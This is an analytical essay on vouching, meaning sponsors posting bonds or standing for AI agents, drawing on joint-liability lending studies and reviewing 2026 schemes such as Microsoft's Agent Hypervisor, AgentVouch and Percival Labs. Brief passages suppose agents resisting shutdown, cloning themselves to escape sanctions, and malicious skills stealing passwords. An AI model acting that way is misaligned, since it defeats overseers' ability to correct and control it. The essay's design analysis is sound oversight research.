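# Holding deployers liable for the AI agents they vouch for: the evidence from joint-liability lending

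## What it means to vouch for an AI agent

A person or company vouches for an AI agent by agreeing to accept a penalty if it misbehaves, in return for the agent's admission to a system that others also use. Some proposals for governing AI agents, and some early software, use vouching to hold deployers responsible for what their agents do. The closest precedent, from development economics, is joint-liability lending. A bank lends to poor borrowers who have no collateral, and when one of them fails to repay, it penalises the others in her group. Economists have modelled the practice since about 1990 and later ran field trials, so there is some evidence on whether penalising one party improves another's conduct.

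### Why a penalty on the agent does not work

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools or accounts to act over many steps with little human direction. OpenAI released its first agent, Operator, in January 2025. It could order groceries or book flights by typing, clicking and scrolling in a web browser. In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Kolt (2026) says language models that produce content on request are like copilots, while agents are like autopilots. A user might tell an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform and leave the planning to it.

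The deployer is the person or organisation that puts an agent to work and for whom it acts (lawyers say "principal"). The developer is the company that trained the model the agent runs on, and many deployers' agents may run on the same model. A shared system is a marketplace, network, workspace or code project where agents of different deployers act and can harm one another. The system operator runs the shared system, admits agents to it and imposes sanctions.

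A system operator that catches an agent cheating has little to threaten it with. Kolt sorts the usual ways of disciplining a human agent into dismissal, legal penalties such as fines, and informal penalties such as a damaged reputation. Fines and disgrace work on people because they want money and esteem, which AI agents do not value by default. Builders could give agents a stake in their own money or freedom, but an agent protecting its own finances would have a conflict of interest with its deployer, and one that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist shutdown. Much of the harm also comes from incompetence rather than from bad motives that a fine could correct, as when a customer-service agent misstates company policy in an unfamiliar case.

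Dismissal looks more promising, since an operator can close an account, but a dismissed agent may be able to return. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) point out that people find it hard to change their bodies and social ties to escape a penalty, whereas a sanctioned agent can potentially clone itself and get new credentials. They compare this to a "phoenix company", which a business's owners set up to leave its liabilities behind.

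The penalty therefore has to fall on someone who has something to lose and cannot come back as a copy. In some cases, Leibo and colleagues would have the agent itself bear the penalty, through registered capital that a court could seize, because without property "AIs have nothing to lose". They doubt that requiring a human or corporate sponsor for every agent would be enough. An owner may die while the agent keeps running, hide behind shell companies, or argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. These objections are serious for an economy-wide rule, but they matter less inside a single shared system, whose operator can refuse entry to agents without sponsors and decide in advance that sponsors are liable even for what they could not have foreseen. A sponsor can still disappear after the agent is admitted, so the agent's access would have to end when that happens.

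### What a vouch consists of

A sponsor vouches for an agent when it agrees, before the agent is admitted to a system, to take a stated loss if the agent commits a stated violation, and the system operator admits the agent because of that agreement. The sponsor is usually the deployer but can be a third party or another agent. The loss, called the sanction, can be of money, standing in the system (such as a rating or rank) or access to it. To be sure of collecting, the operator may require a bond, which is money or standing that the sponsor pledges in advance. Slashing is the automatic taking of some or all of a bond after a violation. An exposure cap is the most a sponsor can lose across all its vouches.

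Vouches can also form a chain, in which each sponsor was itself admitted on another's vouch. Kolt notes that an agent may create other agents to help with a task. If a helper needs access to the same shared system, the agent that created it, which was admitted on its deployer's vouch, might vouch for it.

Take a logistics firm that deploys a purchasing agent in an online marketplace. The agent buys packaging and books freight from sellers who have never dealt with the firm. The marketplace forbids agents to place orders that they mean to cancel once a seller has set goods aside, and it admits the purchasing agent because the firm vouches for it. A violation costs the sponsor S = $40,000 if the operator detects it, which happens with probability d = 0.5. The expected sanction for each violation is then

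d × S = 0.5 × $40,000 = $20,000.

A firm that cares only about expected money would treat a better detection rate and a larger sanction as interchangeable, since a certain loss of $40,000 and a 50% chance of losing $80,000 have the same expected cost. This holds only if the firm has $80,000 to lose. If it has only $30,000 and can walk away from the rest of the penalty, raising the sanction above $30,000 has no effect, and with a 50% chance of detection its expected loss stays at $15,000.

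Several familiar arrangements resemble vouching, and a marketplace might use all of them at once. One is an identity check, which establishes who owns the agent. Leibo and colleagues describe registrars that would verify an agent's operator through government credentials and biometric tests. The marketplace then knows whom to pursue, but the check doesn't determine what, if anything, the owner will lose. The same registrars might also require a stake that the owner forfeits after a violation, which would make the check a vouch.

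A reputation score records an agent's past behavior. It helps little with newcomers, and a deployer can escape a bad score by starting again under another name. If the marketplace attaches the score to the deployer and lowers it whenever one of the deployer's agents misbehaves, the loss of standing is a full sanction.

An insurer covers damage in return for a premium. Leibo and colleagues suggest that agents might need registered capital or insurance to cover the damage they cause, modeled on the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a slave owner set aside for a slave's business dealings and that capped the owner's liability. Insurance serves victims well, but it also reduces the sponsor's loss from a violation. If a policy repays the logistics firm's whole $40,000, a violation costs the firm nothing beyond the premium. With a $10,000 deductible, the firm's expected loss is $5,000, a quarter of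 what it was without insurance.

The oldest of these ideas is that people are responsible for their own tools. A driver is responsible for harm done with a car that works as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it fitted the brakes badly. This responsibility is assigned after the harm, to whomever the injured party can find, and a court decides the amount. A sponsor who vouches for an agent agrees before the agent acts to be the responsible party and to the amount it will owe if the agent causes harm.

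### How joint-liability lending works

*The economics of lending with joint liability* (Ghatak and Guinnane, 1999) sets out four difficulties a bank faces when it lends to a poor household. The bank does not know how risky the borrower is, cannot see whether she uses the loan well, cannot cheaply check a report that her business failed, and has no good way to make her repay if she can but would rather not. Collateral solves much of this for richer customers, but the poor have none. Their neighbours, however, know a good deal about them and can easily penalise them, for example by shunning them. Joint liability gives neighbours a reason to use this knowledge and power on the lender's behalf. Credit cooperatives worked this way in the mid-19th century.

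Grameen Bank in Bangladesh made the method famous. In the procedure described in *Microfinance Beyond Group Lending* (Armendáriz de Aghion and Morduch, 2000), borrowers sort themselves into groups of five. Two members receive loans first. If they repay on time, two more receive loans, and finally the fifth does. The cycle continues as long as everyone repays. If one member defaults, all five in principle lose access to future loans, although Grameen later moved away from group liability.

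Ghatak and Guinnane reduce joint liability to two payments. A borrower whose business succeeds repays her own debt, r, and pays an additional amount, c, if her partner's business has failed. Suppose the two businesses succeed independently, hers with probability 0.9 and her partner's with probability 0.8, and c is $50. Her expected cost of answering for her partner is 0.9 × 0.2 × $50 = $9. In practice, c is often what she gives up by covering a missed instalment so that the group can keep borrowing.

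Economists claim four effects for this extra liability:

- Screening: people who will pay for a partner's failure choose partners they believe to be safe.
- Monitoring: once the loans are out, members watch how their partners use the money and object to recklessness.
- Enforcement: members put pressure on a partner who could repay and refuses.
- Mutual insurance: members cover for a partner who has had bad luck, and expect the same in return.

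Ghatak and Guinnane's own list includes verification instead of insurance. When a borrower says she can't repay, her partners must pay for her, so the bank investigates only if the whole group says it can't repay.

Armendáriz de Aghion and Morduch work out when a single borrower will repay a loan. She earns π from a loan today and could earn π again from a second loan, worth δπ to her now, where δ is below 1 because the money comes later. If she refuses to repay R, she keeps π and gets no second loan. If she repays, she ends up with π − R + δπ. She therefore repays only if R is no more than δπ. With π = $100 and δ = 0.8, the bank can ask for at most $80. A penalty W, such as disgrace in the village or the loss of a pledged cow, raises the limit to δπ + W, so a penalty equivalent to losing $10 raises it to $90. A borrower who could repay but refuses because she gains more by refusing commits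 strategic default. After a violation, a sponsor without a bond faces the same choice, since it can pay the sanction or leave the marketplace and keep the money.

Joint liability did not necessarily cause Grameen's early success. *Microfinance* (Cai, Meki and colleagues, 2023) describes the classic contract as combining group liability with frequent instalments, larger loans after good repayment, encouragement to invest in self-employment and a focus on women. Any of these features might have contributed.

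### Three structures and the evidence for each

Writers on vouching can easily slide between three different arrangements, and the lending evidence does not carry over from one to another.

| Structure | In lending | In the marketplace |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual group | Five neighbours all borrow, and one default costs all of them future loans | Five firms each deploy an agent, and one agent's violation costs all five firms |
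| Guarantor | A cosigner receives no loan and loses something if the borrower defaults | A freight broker vouches for the logistics firm's agent |
| Own agent | One borrower answers alone for the loan that she invests | The logistics firm answers for the agent that it deployed |

The best experiments tested the mutual group, and their results are discouraging. J-PAL's *Group Versus Individual Liability in the Philippines* summarises two trials that Xavier Giné and Dean Karlan ran with the Green Bank of Caraga. In one, the bank converted a random half of its 169 group-lending centres on the island of Leyte to individual liability. In the other, it randomly assigned 68 new communities to group liability, individual liability, or a switch from group to individual liability after the first loan cycle. After three years, borrowers with individual liability were no more likely to default than those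 with group liability. Cai and colleagues cite a second experimental study with the same result. They suggest that embarrassment in front of neighbours may have been enough to keep borrowers repaying, since many lenders that dropped joint liability kept the group meetings and public repayments.

Every borrower in the Philippine trials remained liable for her own loan. The trials measured only the value of adding liability for other borrowers' loans, which was close to zero. For agents, this result is evidence against making the five firms answer for one another, but not against making each firm answer for its own agent.

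Guarantors have a better record. *Cosigners As Collateral* (2008) uses 11,141 loans from a South Indian savings-and-loan scheme in which cosigners pledge their future wages. Loan officers asked riskier borrowers for more cosigners, so loans with more cosigners defaulted more often. To separate the effect of cosigners from that of risk, the study uses a guideline that called for three cosigners up to the middle month of each scheme and two after it. It compares otherwise similar loans on either side of that cutoff and finds that relaxing the requirement by one-sixth raised the probability of default by 7.5 per cent or more. The default figures exclude money recovered from cosigners through the courts, which took about four years to arrive, so the cosigners must have changed what the borrowers themselves paid. The data do not show whether they did so by screening borrowers, pressing them to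 repay or helping them out in bad months.

Theory suggests that guarantors will be careful if they gain nothing from what they guarantee. Bond and Rai (2004), in *Cosigned Or Group Loans*, observe that nobody cosigns a loan he expects to go unpaid, since he gets nothing out of it. Members of a borrowing group, however, all receive loans and may come out ahead even if everyone defaults. A deployer is more like the group member because it benefits from the agent it vouches for. If the purchasing agent saves the logistics firm $50,000 a year and the firm knows the agent will commit one violation, the firm still vouches for it because the savings exceed the expected sanction of $20,000. A freight broker with no share in the savings would decline.

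The nearest parallel to a deployer vouching for its own agent is ordinary individual lending, with the agent in the place of the business the borrower invests in. There is no peer to provide pressure or mutual insurance, but the deployer still chooses and supervises the agent. Armendáriz de Aghion and Morduch report that individual-liability programmes in the 1990s had arrears of 4% in Russia, 3.4% in urban Albania and under 1% in rural Albania, as good as or better than the Chinese programmes, most of which used groups. The comparison is loose, since the Russian and urban Albanian borrowers were much richer and all three programmes took collateral. For the design of bonds, it matters that the Russian lenders accepted household goods of mainly personal value, because they cared less about an item's resale value than about how much the household would hate to lose it.

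### The argument for vouching

The case for vouching rests on five premises:

1. Sponsors know more about their agents than the system operator does.
2. Sponsors can change how their agents behave, for instance by restricting an agent's tools or stopping it.
3. The operator can show that a violation took place and which sponsor is responsible for it.
4. Sponsors cannot cheaply evade the rule.
5. Sponsors will still pay when many agents fail at once.

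If all five conditions hold, a large enough sanction should lead sponsors to keep unsafe agents out and supervise the ones they bring in, and agents in the shared system will do less harm than they would without the sanction.

Screening depends on the first premise and supervision on the second, so vouching could still work, though less well, if one of the two failed. For example, a deployer that understands its agent no better than the marketplace does can still limit what the agent may spend. Both screening and supervision also depend on the size of the expected sanction, which shrinks if the remaining premises fail. If the operator can trace only four in five detected violations to a sponsor, and only half of those sponsors pay, the expected sanction in the marketplace example falls from $20,000 to $8,000.

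Parties can evade the rule in several ways. Free-riding means leaving others who are also liable to do the checking or pay for a failure. Collusion is an agreement between sponsor and sponsored, or among sponsors, to defeat the purpose of the rule. A party can also secretly run many accounts that appear independent and vouch for one another. Computer scientists call these fake identities Sybil identities.

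Lending theory helps least with the fifth premise. A correlated failure occurs when many agents fail at once from one cause, such as a flaw in a shared model. If the logistics firm vouches for ten agents that run on one model and the marketplace detects violations by five of them in the same week, the firm owes $200,000, which may be more than it has. Ghatak and Guinnane's basic lending model does not cover this case, because it assumes that one borrower's success or failure is unrelated to another's.

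## Vouching schemes already built for AI agents

In early 2026 several developers published vouching schemes for AI agents or to address problems that agents cause. Microsoft built one into a toolkit for companies. Two smaller projects invite people to stake money on agents and the people behind them, and a fourth scheme protects open-source software projects from careless contributors. The schemes differ in who vouches and what that party can lose.

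### Agents that vouch for other agents

Microsoft announced its Agent Governance Toolkit, open-source software for controlling agents while they run, in *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026). One component, documented in Microsoft's *Agent Hypervisor*, supervises sessions in which several agents work together. Each agent has a trust score between 0 and 1 that determines what it may do. An agent that scores above 0.60 can take actions the system can undo. An agent with a lower score stays in a sandbox, where it can read and do research but change nothing. Irreversible actions require a score above 0.95 and a consensus decision.

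A vouch lets an agent pass the 0.60 threshold early. In Microsoft's example, a sponsor agent with a score of 0.92 pledges its standing for an agent with a score of 0.45, which can then take reversible actions.

Suppose the second agent is the logistics firm's purchasing agent, new to the marketplace, and it reserves goods that it intends to cancel. Once the software detects the violation, it identifies the purchasing agent as the one at fault and imposes the full penalty on it. The software then slashes the standing pledged by the sponsor and any other agent that vouched for the purchasing agent. The purchasing agent goes into quarantine and then to the sandbox, and the software records the losses in a ledger. Microsoft calls this arrangement a "vouch chain", but in its diagrams the penalty reaches only the agents that vouched directly for the offender, and Microsoft gives no rule for whoever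 vouched for the sponsor.

A sponsor may also lose standing when nobody has cheated. If one step of a shared job fails, the software undoes the finished steps in reverse order, and if that fails too, it imposes the joint-liability penalty. The sponsor could therefore lose standing because of a broken cancellation page on a seller's website, if the software attributes the failure to the purchasing agent.

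Microsoft doesn't say how much a sponsor's score falls after a violation, and the amount matters a great deal because access depends on thresholds. For example, a sponsor that falls from 0.92 to 0.72 after a first violation keeps the same access under the public preview's default settings. A second loss of the same size would take it to 0.52 and into the sandbox, where it would lose nearly all its access.

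The operator can cap each sponsor's exposure, but there is no cap by default. Microsoft's sample code sets the cap at 1,000 without naming a unit, which is hard to reconcile with trust scores that have a maximum of 1.

It is unclear whether sponsorship works in the version that people can download. The code probably exists, since Microsoft marks joint liability as finished on its roadmap for the first quarter of 2026 and lists 39 automated tests for the module that contains it. Microsoft also warns users that the public preview refuses all requests for temporary extra access, but gives no such warning about sponsorship. However, the documentation has sample code for most other features and none for vouching. Microsoft's *Changelog*, in a copy that runs to March 2026, has no entry on sponsorship, vouching or slashing.

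Microsoft's draft specification of May 2026, *Agent Hypervisor Execution Control* (2026), gives more reason for doubt, because its requirements for any version of the software do not include penalising sponsors. The record kept for each agent in a session has fields for its identifier, scores and level of access, but none for a sponsor. The access rule sends every agent with a score of 0.60 or less to the sandbox, with no exception for sponsored agents.

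The specification mentions sponsors in one place, where it requires a sponsor's attestation before an agent can get temporary permission for irreversible actions. It sets no penalty for a sponsor whose attestation proves wrong. It also lists "liability violation" and "cascade slash" as reasons for quarantining an agent, but Microsoft acknowledges that its reference version does not enforce quarantine at runtime. A company wanting to rely on joint liability would have to test the feature itself. Microsoft publishes figures for the software's speed, but none for how often sponsors lose standing or whether agents behave better as a result.

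Siddique, one of the module's builders, describes a different rule in *Engineering the Agent Hypervisor*. Agents must sign whatever they hand to one another, and by signing they accept some liability. If something goes wrong further along, every agent that signed has its trust score lowered.

Suppose a stock-keeping agent reports a shortage of boxes, a planning agent turns the report into an order, and the purchasing agent places it. If the order is fraudulent, all three lose standing under Siddique's rule, but only the purchasing agent and its sponsor do in Microsoft's documented example. Each signature under Siddique's rule covers one piece of work, whereas a sponsor in Microsoft's example answers for whatever the agent does once it has access.

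Siddique expects this to make agents check what they receive and refuse work from peers with low scores. Agents have no natural concern for their scores, but this could still happen because a builder can program them to refuse. The rule works less well when it holds an agent responsible for how others use its work. The stock-keeping agent is penalized if the purchasing agent misuses an accurate report, even though it can't control what the purchasing agent does.

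### Money staked on the authors of skills

AgentVouch runs a marketplace for skills, which are files of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent installs to do a new task. A malicious skill can steal passwords or open a back door into a computer. Backers vouch for a skill's author by staking USDC, a digital currency pegged to the US dollar, and buyers can look up these stakes before installing a skill. The stake covers the author's conduct in general, so people who backed an author because of one skill can lose money in a dispute over another.

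An author might post a $50 bond and have two backers who stake $400 between them. If the author sells 1,000 copies of a skill at $1 each, AgentVouch gives the author 60% of the revenue, or $600, and divides the remaining $400 of revenue between the backers in proportion to their stakes.

A buyer then finds that the skill steals passwords and opens a dispute. At that moment the software records everyone who backs the author, which fixes the list of people who may have to pay. If the buyer wins, the author's $50 is taken first and the backers' stakes cover the rest of the penalty. The buyer may also get a refund from the author's earnings if the author hasn't yet withdrawn them, but by default authors can withdraw immediately.

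Even if the backers lose all $400, they have already received $400 from the sales. Unlike Bond and Rai's cosigners, AgentVouch's backers earn money on every sale, including sales of a skill that turns out to be harmful. They still have a reason to avoid an author who will be caught before much revenue has come in, but backing an author whose fraud stays hidden through a thousand sales leaves them no worse off than backing nobody.

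A free skill can steal passwords just as well as a paid one, but its backers have even less reason to be careful, because AgentVouch limits the loss to the author's own bond. An author who keeps a free skill off the blockchain needs no bond at all.

The reputation score has a similar weakness. An author gains 10 points for each dollar staked, whether by a backer or by the author, and loses 1,000 points for each lost dispute, so an author can make up the points lost in a dispute by staking another $100. The record of lost disputes, which AgentVouch shows separately, is a better guide for buyers. AgentVouch's sample installation script rejects any author who has lost a dispute.

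Backers on AgentVouch cannot yet lose real money, because it runs on devnet, a test network of the Solana blockchain where tokens have no monetary value. AgentVouch nonetheless tells agents that a backer of a malicious agent will "lose real money". In March 2026 it held a competition for the best skill and offered prizes in real cryptocurrency, though stakes on the platform were test money. Its documentation contains sample figures for stakes and disputes but no results from actual use. AgentVouch lists chains of vouching as a feature it has yet to build, so those who vouch for a backer lose nothing when that backer vouches for a malicious agent.

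### Deposits for access to AI models

Percival Labs, a company in Bellingham, Washington, wants AI companies to require deposits and sponsors from their customers. *Economic Trust Staking as an Access Control Mechanism for AI Model Inference* (Carroll, 2026) set out the plan on the day Anthropic reported that three AI laboratories had opened more than 24,000 fake accounts and held over 16 million exchanges with its Claude model to train competing models on the answers. When Anthropic closes such an account, its owner can open another for almost nothing.

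Under Carroll's plan, a customer with no deposit and no sponsor would get only slow, basic access. Normal access would require a minimum deposit and one sponsor, and the two higher tiers would require larger deposits and three or five sponsors. The customer is often a deployer, because companies that run agents commonly buy model access from developers. The deposit is therefore much like a bond that a deployer posts for its own agent, and the sponsors' stakes provide additional security.

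Anyone who reports a customer for a violation would have to put up collateral worth 10% of the possible penalty, to discourage frivolous accusations. Three randomly chosen investigators would examine the evidence without knowing whom it concerns, and the accused would have 14 days to respond. A randomly chosen jury could then order a slashing by a 75% majority, and a separate body would hear appeals. After a conviction, the customer's whole deposit would be at risk, and each sponsor would lose between 25% and 100% of its stake, depending on how serious the violation was. Sponsors' trust scores would also fall temporarily, which would reduce their own access and their ability to vouch for others.

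Carroll contradicts these figures later in the same document. A list of permanent limits caps slashing at 50% per incident and limits the penalty for a first offence to a warning and a lower score. After a severe violation, a sponsor with $10,000 at stake might lose $10,000, $5,000 or nothing, depending on which passage applies.

The exemption for first offences could defeat the plan. Carroll calculates that 24,000 fake accounts would put more than $2.4 million at risk, or about $100 per account. But an attacker who abandons each account after its first conviction would receive only warnings and keep the money. A design meant to stop people from using throwaway accounts has to take the money at the first offence.

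Percival Labs has also started a service for agents, described in its *Vouch*. Programmers can already use it to register an agent and look up its trust score, and the first agent was registered in February 2026. The company says it is still "building" the payment system for staking and lists community governance as "planned". The service therefore can't yet provide evidence on whether the fear of losing a stake makes sponsors careful.

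Percival Labs promises people who stake money on agents a return of 8% to 20% a year, paid from fees on the agents' activity. At 8%, a $10,000 stake earns $800 a year. If one slashing costs at most $5,000, as Carroll's cap implies, the staker makes money on average if the chance of a slashing is below 16% a year. At 20%, the break-even chance rises to 40%. This calculation leaves out what the money could have earned elsewhere and any loss of reputation, but it shows that a staker can rationally back an agent she expects to misbehave every few years.

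### Admission without liability

In February 2026 the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto released a system also called Vouch, which has no connection with Percival Labs. Willison (2026) explains in *Vouch* that AI tools had made it so easy to propose changes to open-source software that maintainers were receiving many worthless ones. A project that adopts Hashimoto's system accepts changes only from users an existing contributor has vouched for. Contributors can also block a user from the project by denouncing them.

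Suppose a maintainer vouches for a student, whose coding agent then submits forty broken changes. Another maintainer denounces the student, and the project stops accepting the student's work. It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem* describes how projects can share a list of vouched and denounced contributors. Other projects that use the same list may also reject the student's work.

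The maintainer who vouched for the student loses nothing. Neither Willison nor It's FOSS describes any penalty for a bad vouch. Hashimoto lets each project decide who may vouch and on what grounds, so a project could add a penalty, such as barring anyone who has sponsored two denounced users from vouching again. Without such a rule, the system only checks who gets in. Sponsors may still feel some pressure, because they often vouch in public comments and a bad choice is embarrassing, much like missing a loan payment when the neighbours are watching.

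Hashimoto's Vouch penalizes the deployer, although sponsors risk nothing. When a project blocks a user, that user is normally the person who set the agent to work. If that person opens a new account, it is useless until somebody vouches for it. How severe the penalty is depends on how freely contributors vouch for strangers, and Hashimoto's guidance is that "There's no reason for getting vouched to be difficult." He built the system to stop people who submit careless work in passing, and someone willing to make a little effort could probably get back in.

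### Who the sponsor is

In none of these four schemes does the deployer vouch for its own agent.

| Scheme | Who vouches | For whom | What the sponsor can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Hypervisor | Another agent | An agent with a low trust score | Trust score and, below the threshold, access |
| AgentVouch | Anyone with a digital wallet | The author of a skill | A stake, at present in test money |
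| Percival Labs' plan | People and organisations with established trust | A customer of an AI company | Up to half or all of a stake, and trust score |
| Hashimoto's Vouch | Existing contributors | A person who wants to contribute | Nothing, unless a project adds a penalty |

A lower trust score deters no one unless a person or company loses something as a result. This problem is clearest in Agent Hypervisor, where the sponsor is itself an agent. The size of the loss depends on how much the agent's access is worth and how long it is suspended. Suppose an agent saves its deployer $50,000 a year. A month in the sandbox costs the deployer about $4,200, and five minutes of quarantine, the default in Microsoft's specification, costs about 48 cents. Both are small compared with the $40,000 sanction in the marketplace example.

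The deployer might avoid even the larger loss. If the logistics firm runs several agents with good scores, it can retire the penalised agent, start a new one and have another of its agents vouch for the replacement. The exposure cap does not prevent this because it applies to each sponsoring agent separately, so a firm with ten such agents has ten allowances for failure.

A different problem arises when the two agents belong to different firms. If a freight broker's agent vouches for the logistics firm's purchasing agent and the purchasing agent cheats, the broker loses the use of a well-trusted agent, even though it may never have known about the vouch. The logistics firm chose the purchasing agent and wrote its instructions, but suffers only the demotion of an agent that had little standing. After this had happened a few times, brokers would presumably forbid their agents to vouch for other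 firms' agents.

Backers who stake their own money have something to lose once the money is real, but they do not control the author. A person who stakes $200 on a stranger's skill can read the code first and withdraw the stake later if the rules allow it, but cannot restrict what the author publishes next. Although the cosigners in the South Indian loan scheme also lacked formal control over borrowers, they could press them to repay or help them through a bad month. A speculator who knows an author only as a wallet address is unlikely to be able to do either. Such backers might help screen authors, but they are poorly placed to supervise them.

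A system operator could fix much of this by scoring deployers instead of individual agents, and by refusing any vouch that the sponsoring agent's deployer has not approved. The operator would first have to know which agents belong to which deployer. AgentVouch leaves identity to outside registries, like those Ethereum's *ERC-8004* proposes for agents. An agent's registry entry is enough only if it leads to a person or company that can pay.

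## Whether sponsors can screen out unsafe agents

Vouching keeps unsafe agents out only if sponsors decline to vouch for them. A sponsor has a reason to decline when it expects to lose more from an agent's violations than it gains from the agent's access. To make that comparison, it has to know roughly how likely a violation is.

### The sponsor's decision rule

Let b be what a year of access is worth to the sponsor, and q the probability that the agent commits a violation in that year. As before, the operator detects a violation with probability d and then takes S from the sponsor. A sponsor that cares only about expected money vouches when

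b > q × d × S.

In the marketplace example, d × S is $20,000, so a sponsor whose access is worth $2,000 breaks even when q, the chance of a violation, is 10%. It vouches for an agent with a 5% chance, because the expected loss is $1,000, and refuses one with a 15% chance, because the expected loss is $3,000.

The cutoff rises with the value of access. An agent worth $10,000 a year is admitted at any q below 50%. An operator can justify that cutoff if a violation costs sellers about $20,000, because the sponsor then bears, on average, the harm its agent does. If a violation costs sellers $60,000, the sanction has to be $120,000 for the sponsor to bear that harm on average.

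A sponsor that misjudges q can vouch for an unsafe agent or keep out a safe one. Suppose the logistics firm estimates its agent's q at 5% when it is really 20%. The firm vouches, expecting to gain $1,000, but on average it loses $2,000 and is sanctioned only after the sellers have been harmed. If the firm instead estimates q at 15% when it is really 5%, it keeps the agent out and forgoes $1,000.

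A larger sanction does not improve screening if the sponsor can't tell safe agents from unsafe ones. Suppose half of a sponsor's candidate agents have a q of 2% and half have a q of 20%. A sponsor that can tell them apart vouches only for the safe half, whether the sanction is $30,000 or $40,000. A sponsor that can't must use the average, 11%. At $30,000, its expected loss is $1,650 per agent, so it vouches for all of them. Raising the sanction to $40,000 raises the expected loss to $2,200, so it vouches for none. The larger sanction reduces the number of agents that get in without improving the mix of safe and unsafe ones.

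### How joint liability sorts borrowers

Lending theorists assume that neighbours know one another's chances of success. Ghatak (1999), in *Group lending, local information and peer selection*, works out what follows if borrowers know this and the bank does not.

Take a borrower who repays with probability p. She owes the extra payment c when her own business succeeds and her partner's fails. If she replaces a risky partner with a safe one, she saves on average

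p × c × (p_safe − p_risky).

Let safe borrowers repay with probability 0.9 and risky ones with probability 0.6, and let c be $50. Having a safe partner instead of a risky one is worth 0.9 × $50 × 0.3 = $13.50 to a safe borrower and 0.6 × $50 × 0.3 = $9 to a risky one. It is worth more to the safe borrower because a borrower owes c only when their own business succeeds, and safe borrowers succeed more often. A risky borrower will therefore offer at most $9 for a safe partner (perhaps as unpaid work), while a safe borrower would want at least $13.50 to give one up. So safe borrowers pair with each other, and risky borrowers have to do the same.

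The bank offers everyone the same contract but ends up charging risky borrowers more. A safe borrower whose business succeeds expects to pay 0.1 × $50 = $5 for her partner, and a risky one expects to pay 0.4 × $50 = $20. A bank that lends to individuals at a single interest rate may have to set that rate so high to cover risky borrowers' defaults that safe borrowers stay away. Joint liability makes borrowing cheaper for safe borrowers, so they return, and the bank can lower the rate. Ghatak finds that in some cases even the risky borrowers end up better off.

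*Screening by the Company You Keep* (Ghatak, 2000) shows how a lender can use joint liability to screen borrowers. The lender offers a choice between a low interest rate with a large c, the payment a borrower owes if a partner fails, and a high rate with a small c. Safe borrowers will prefer the large c because their partners rarely fail. *Joint Liability Lending and the Peer Selection Effect* (Gangopadhyay, Ghatak and Lensink) later corrected the contracts by capping c at the borrower's own debt. If c were any larger, the group would do better to pay off the failed loan and report that everyone had succeeded.

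A marketplace could offer deployers a similar choice without putting them in groups. If one option is a $100 entry fee with a $40,000 sanction, the other is a $1,000 fee with a $10,000 sanction, and the detection rate is 0.5, a deployer that estimates its agent's q at below 6% expects to save money by choosing the larger sanction. The operator can therefore infer from the choice whether the deployer's estimate is above or below 6%, though the estimate might be wrong. If the sanction is much larger than a seller's loss, a deployer caught by the seller will try to pay the seller not to report it.

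The matching result is less useful to a marketplace than to a bank. Risky borrowers still get loans, which the bank accepts because they pay more. Careless deployers could likewise form their own group and enter the marketplace, where sellers would still bear the harm. The result also depends on borrowers knowing exactly how risky the others are. Ghatak suggests that relaxing assumptions like this one may help explain why group lending has had mixed results.

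### What sponsors know in practice

*Referrals* (Bryan, Karlan and Zinman, 2015) describes the closest test of vouching, run with the South African lender Opportunity Finance. Each borrower was liable only for their own loan. Between February 2008 and July 2009, the lender gave every newly approved borrower one card to pass to a friend and offered 100 rand (about $12, or about 2% of a typical referrer's monthly income) for a successful referral.

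A sponsor who gains when a friend repays can choose a friend who is more likely to repay or put pressure on the one she chose, and comparing repayment rates alone doesn't show which she did. The lender therefore set the bonus terms twice. Half the cards promised the bonus if the friend's loan was approved, and the other half promised it only if the friend repaid on time. Once a friend had a loan, the lender phoned the referrer and, for a random half of each group, changed the terms without prior warning. It offered those in the approval group a second bonus if the friend repaid, and told those in the repayment group that they would get their money at once, whether or not the friend repaid.

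Referrers who began with the same promise chose their friends for the same reasons, so any later difference in how those friends repaid must come from pressure or help after the loan. Referrers who ended with the same incentive had the same reason to apply pressure, so a difference in how their friends repaid points to which friends they chose. The table shows the share of loans that the lender wrote off as unrecoverable.

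| Bonus promised before the referral | No reward for repayment after approval | Reward for repayment after approval |
|---|---|---|
| If the loan is approved | 15.5% | 4.7% |
| If the loan is repaid | 18.8% | 9.2% |

Each row shows a large fall from left to right, which is the effect of enforcement. Each column shows a small rise from top to bottom, whereas successful screening would have produced a fall. When Bryan and colleagues pool the groups, the enforcement incentive cuts write-offs by about 10 percentage points, and the screening incentive raises them by 4 points, a rise that is not statistically significant. With only 245 loans, from 430 referrals, the screening estimate is imprecise and compatible with anything from a 4-point fall to a 12-point rise.

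The referrers seem to have tried to screen. Those whose bonus depended on repayment referred fewer relatives and more colleagues and fellow churchgoers. Bryan and colleagues cautiously conclude that referrers knew nothing useful about repayment that the lender did not already know. The lender used scores from South Africa's credit bureaus, which are good. It approved 55% of referred applicants and 23% of others, so referrers may have been good at spotting creditworthy friends whom the lender would have recognised anyway. A lender without credit records might learn more from referrers.

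Some sponsors in a Kolkata experiment did know more about who would perform well. Beaman and Magruder (2012), in *Who Gets the Job Referral?*, paid 561 men to solve puzzles by arranging coloured swatches according to logical rules. They then offered each man money to bring a friend who would be good at the task. They offered some a fixed fee of 60, 80 or 110 rupees, and others 60 rupees plus a bonus of up to 20 or 50 rupees if the friend did well. To rule out coaching and side payments, they told each pair before the friend began that the sponsor would get the full bonus however the friend performed. Any improvement in the friends' performance therefore had to come from the sponsors' choice of friend.

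On average, performance pay made no difference to how well the friends did. Among men offered the larger bonus, however, a sponsor who scored one standard deviation higher on the puzzles brought a friend who scored about 0.4 standard deviations higher. With a fixed fee, the two scores were almost unrelated. Good solvers could also predict how their friends would do, while poor solvers' predictions were almost useless. Age, education, occupation and even cognitive test scores did not explain the good solvers' success, so an employer could not easily have identified them from their CVs.

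Beaman and Magruder explain the result with a small model. Suppose a sponsor can bring either a friend he judges able or a relative he judges weak, and helping the relative is worth g more to him. If his judgements are right with probability a, the able friend earns him the bonus P with probability a and the relative earns it with probability 1 − a. He brings the able friend only if

P > g / (2a − 1).

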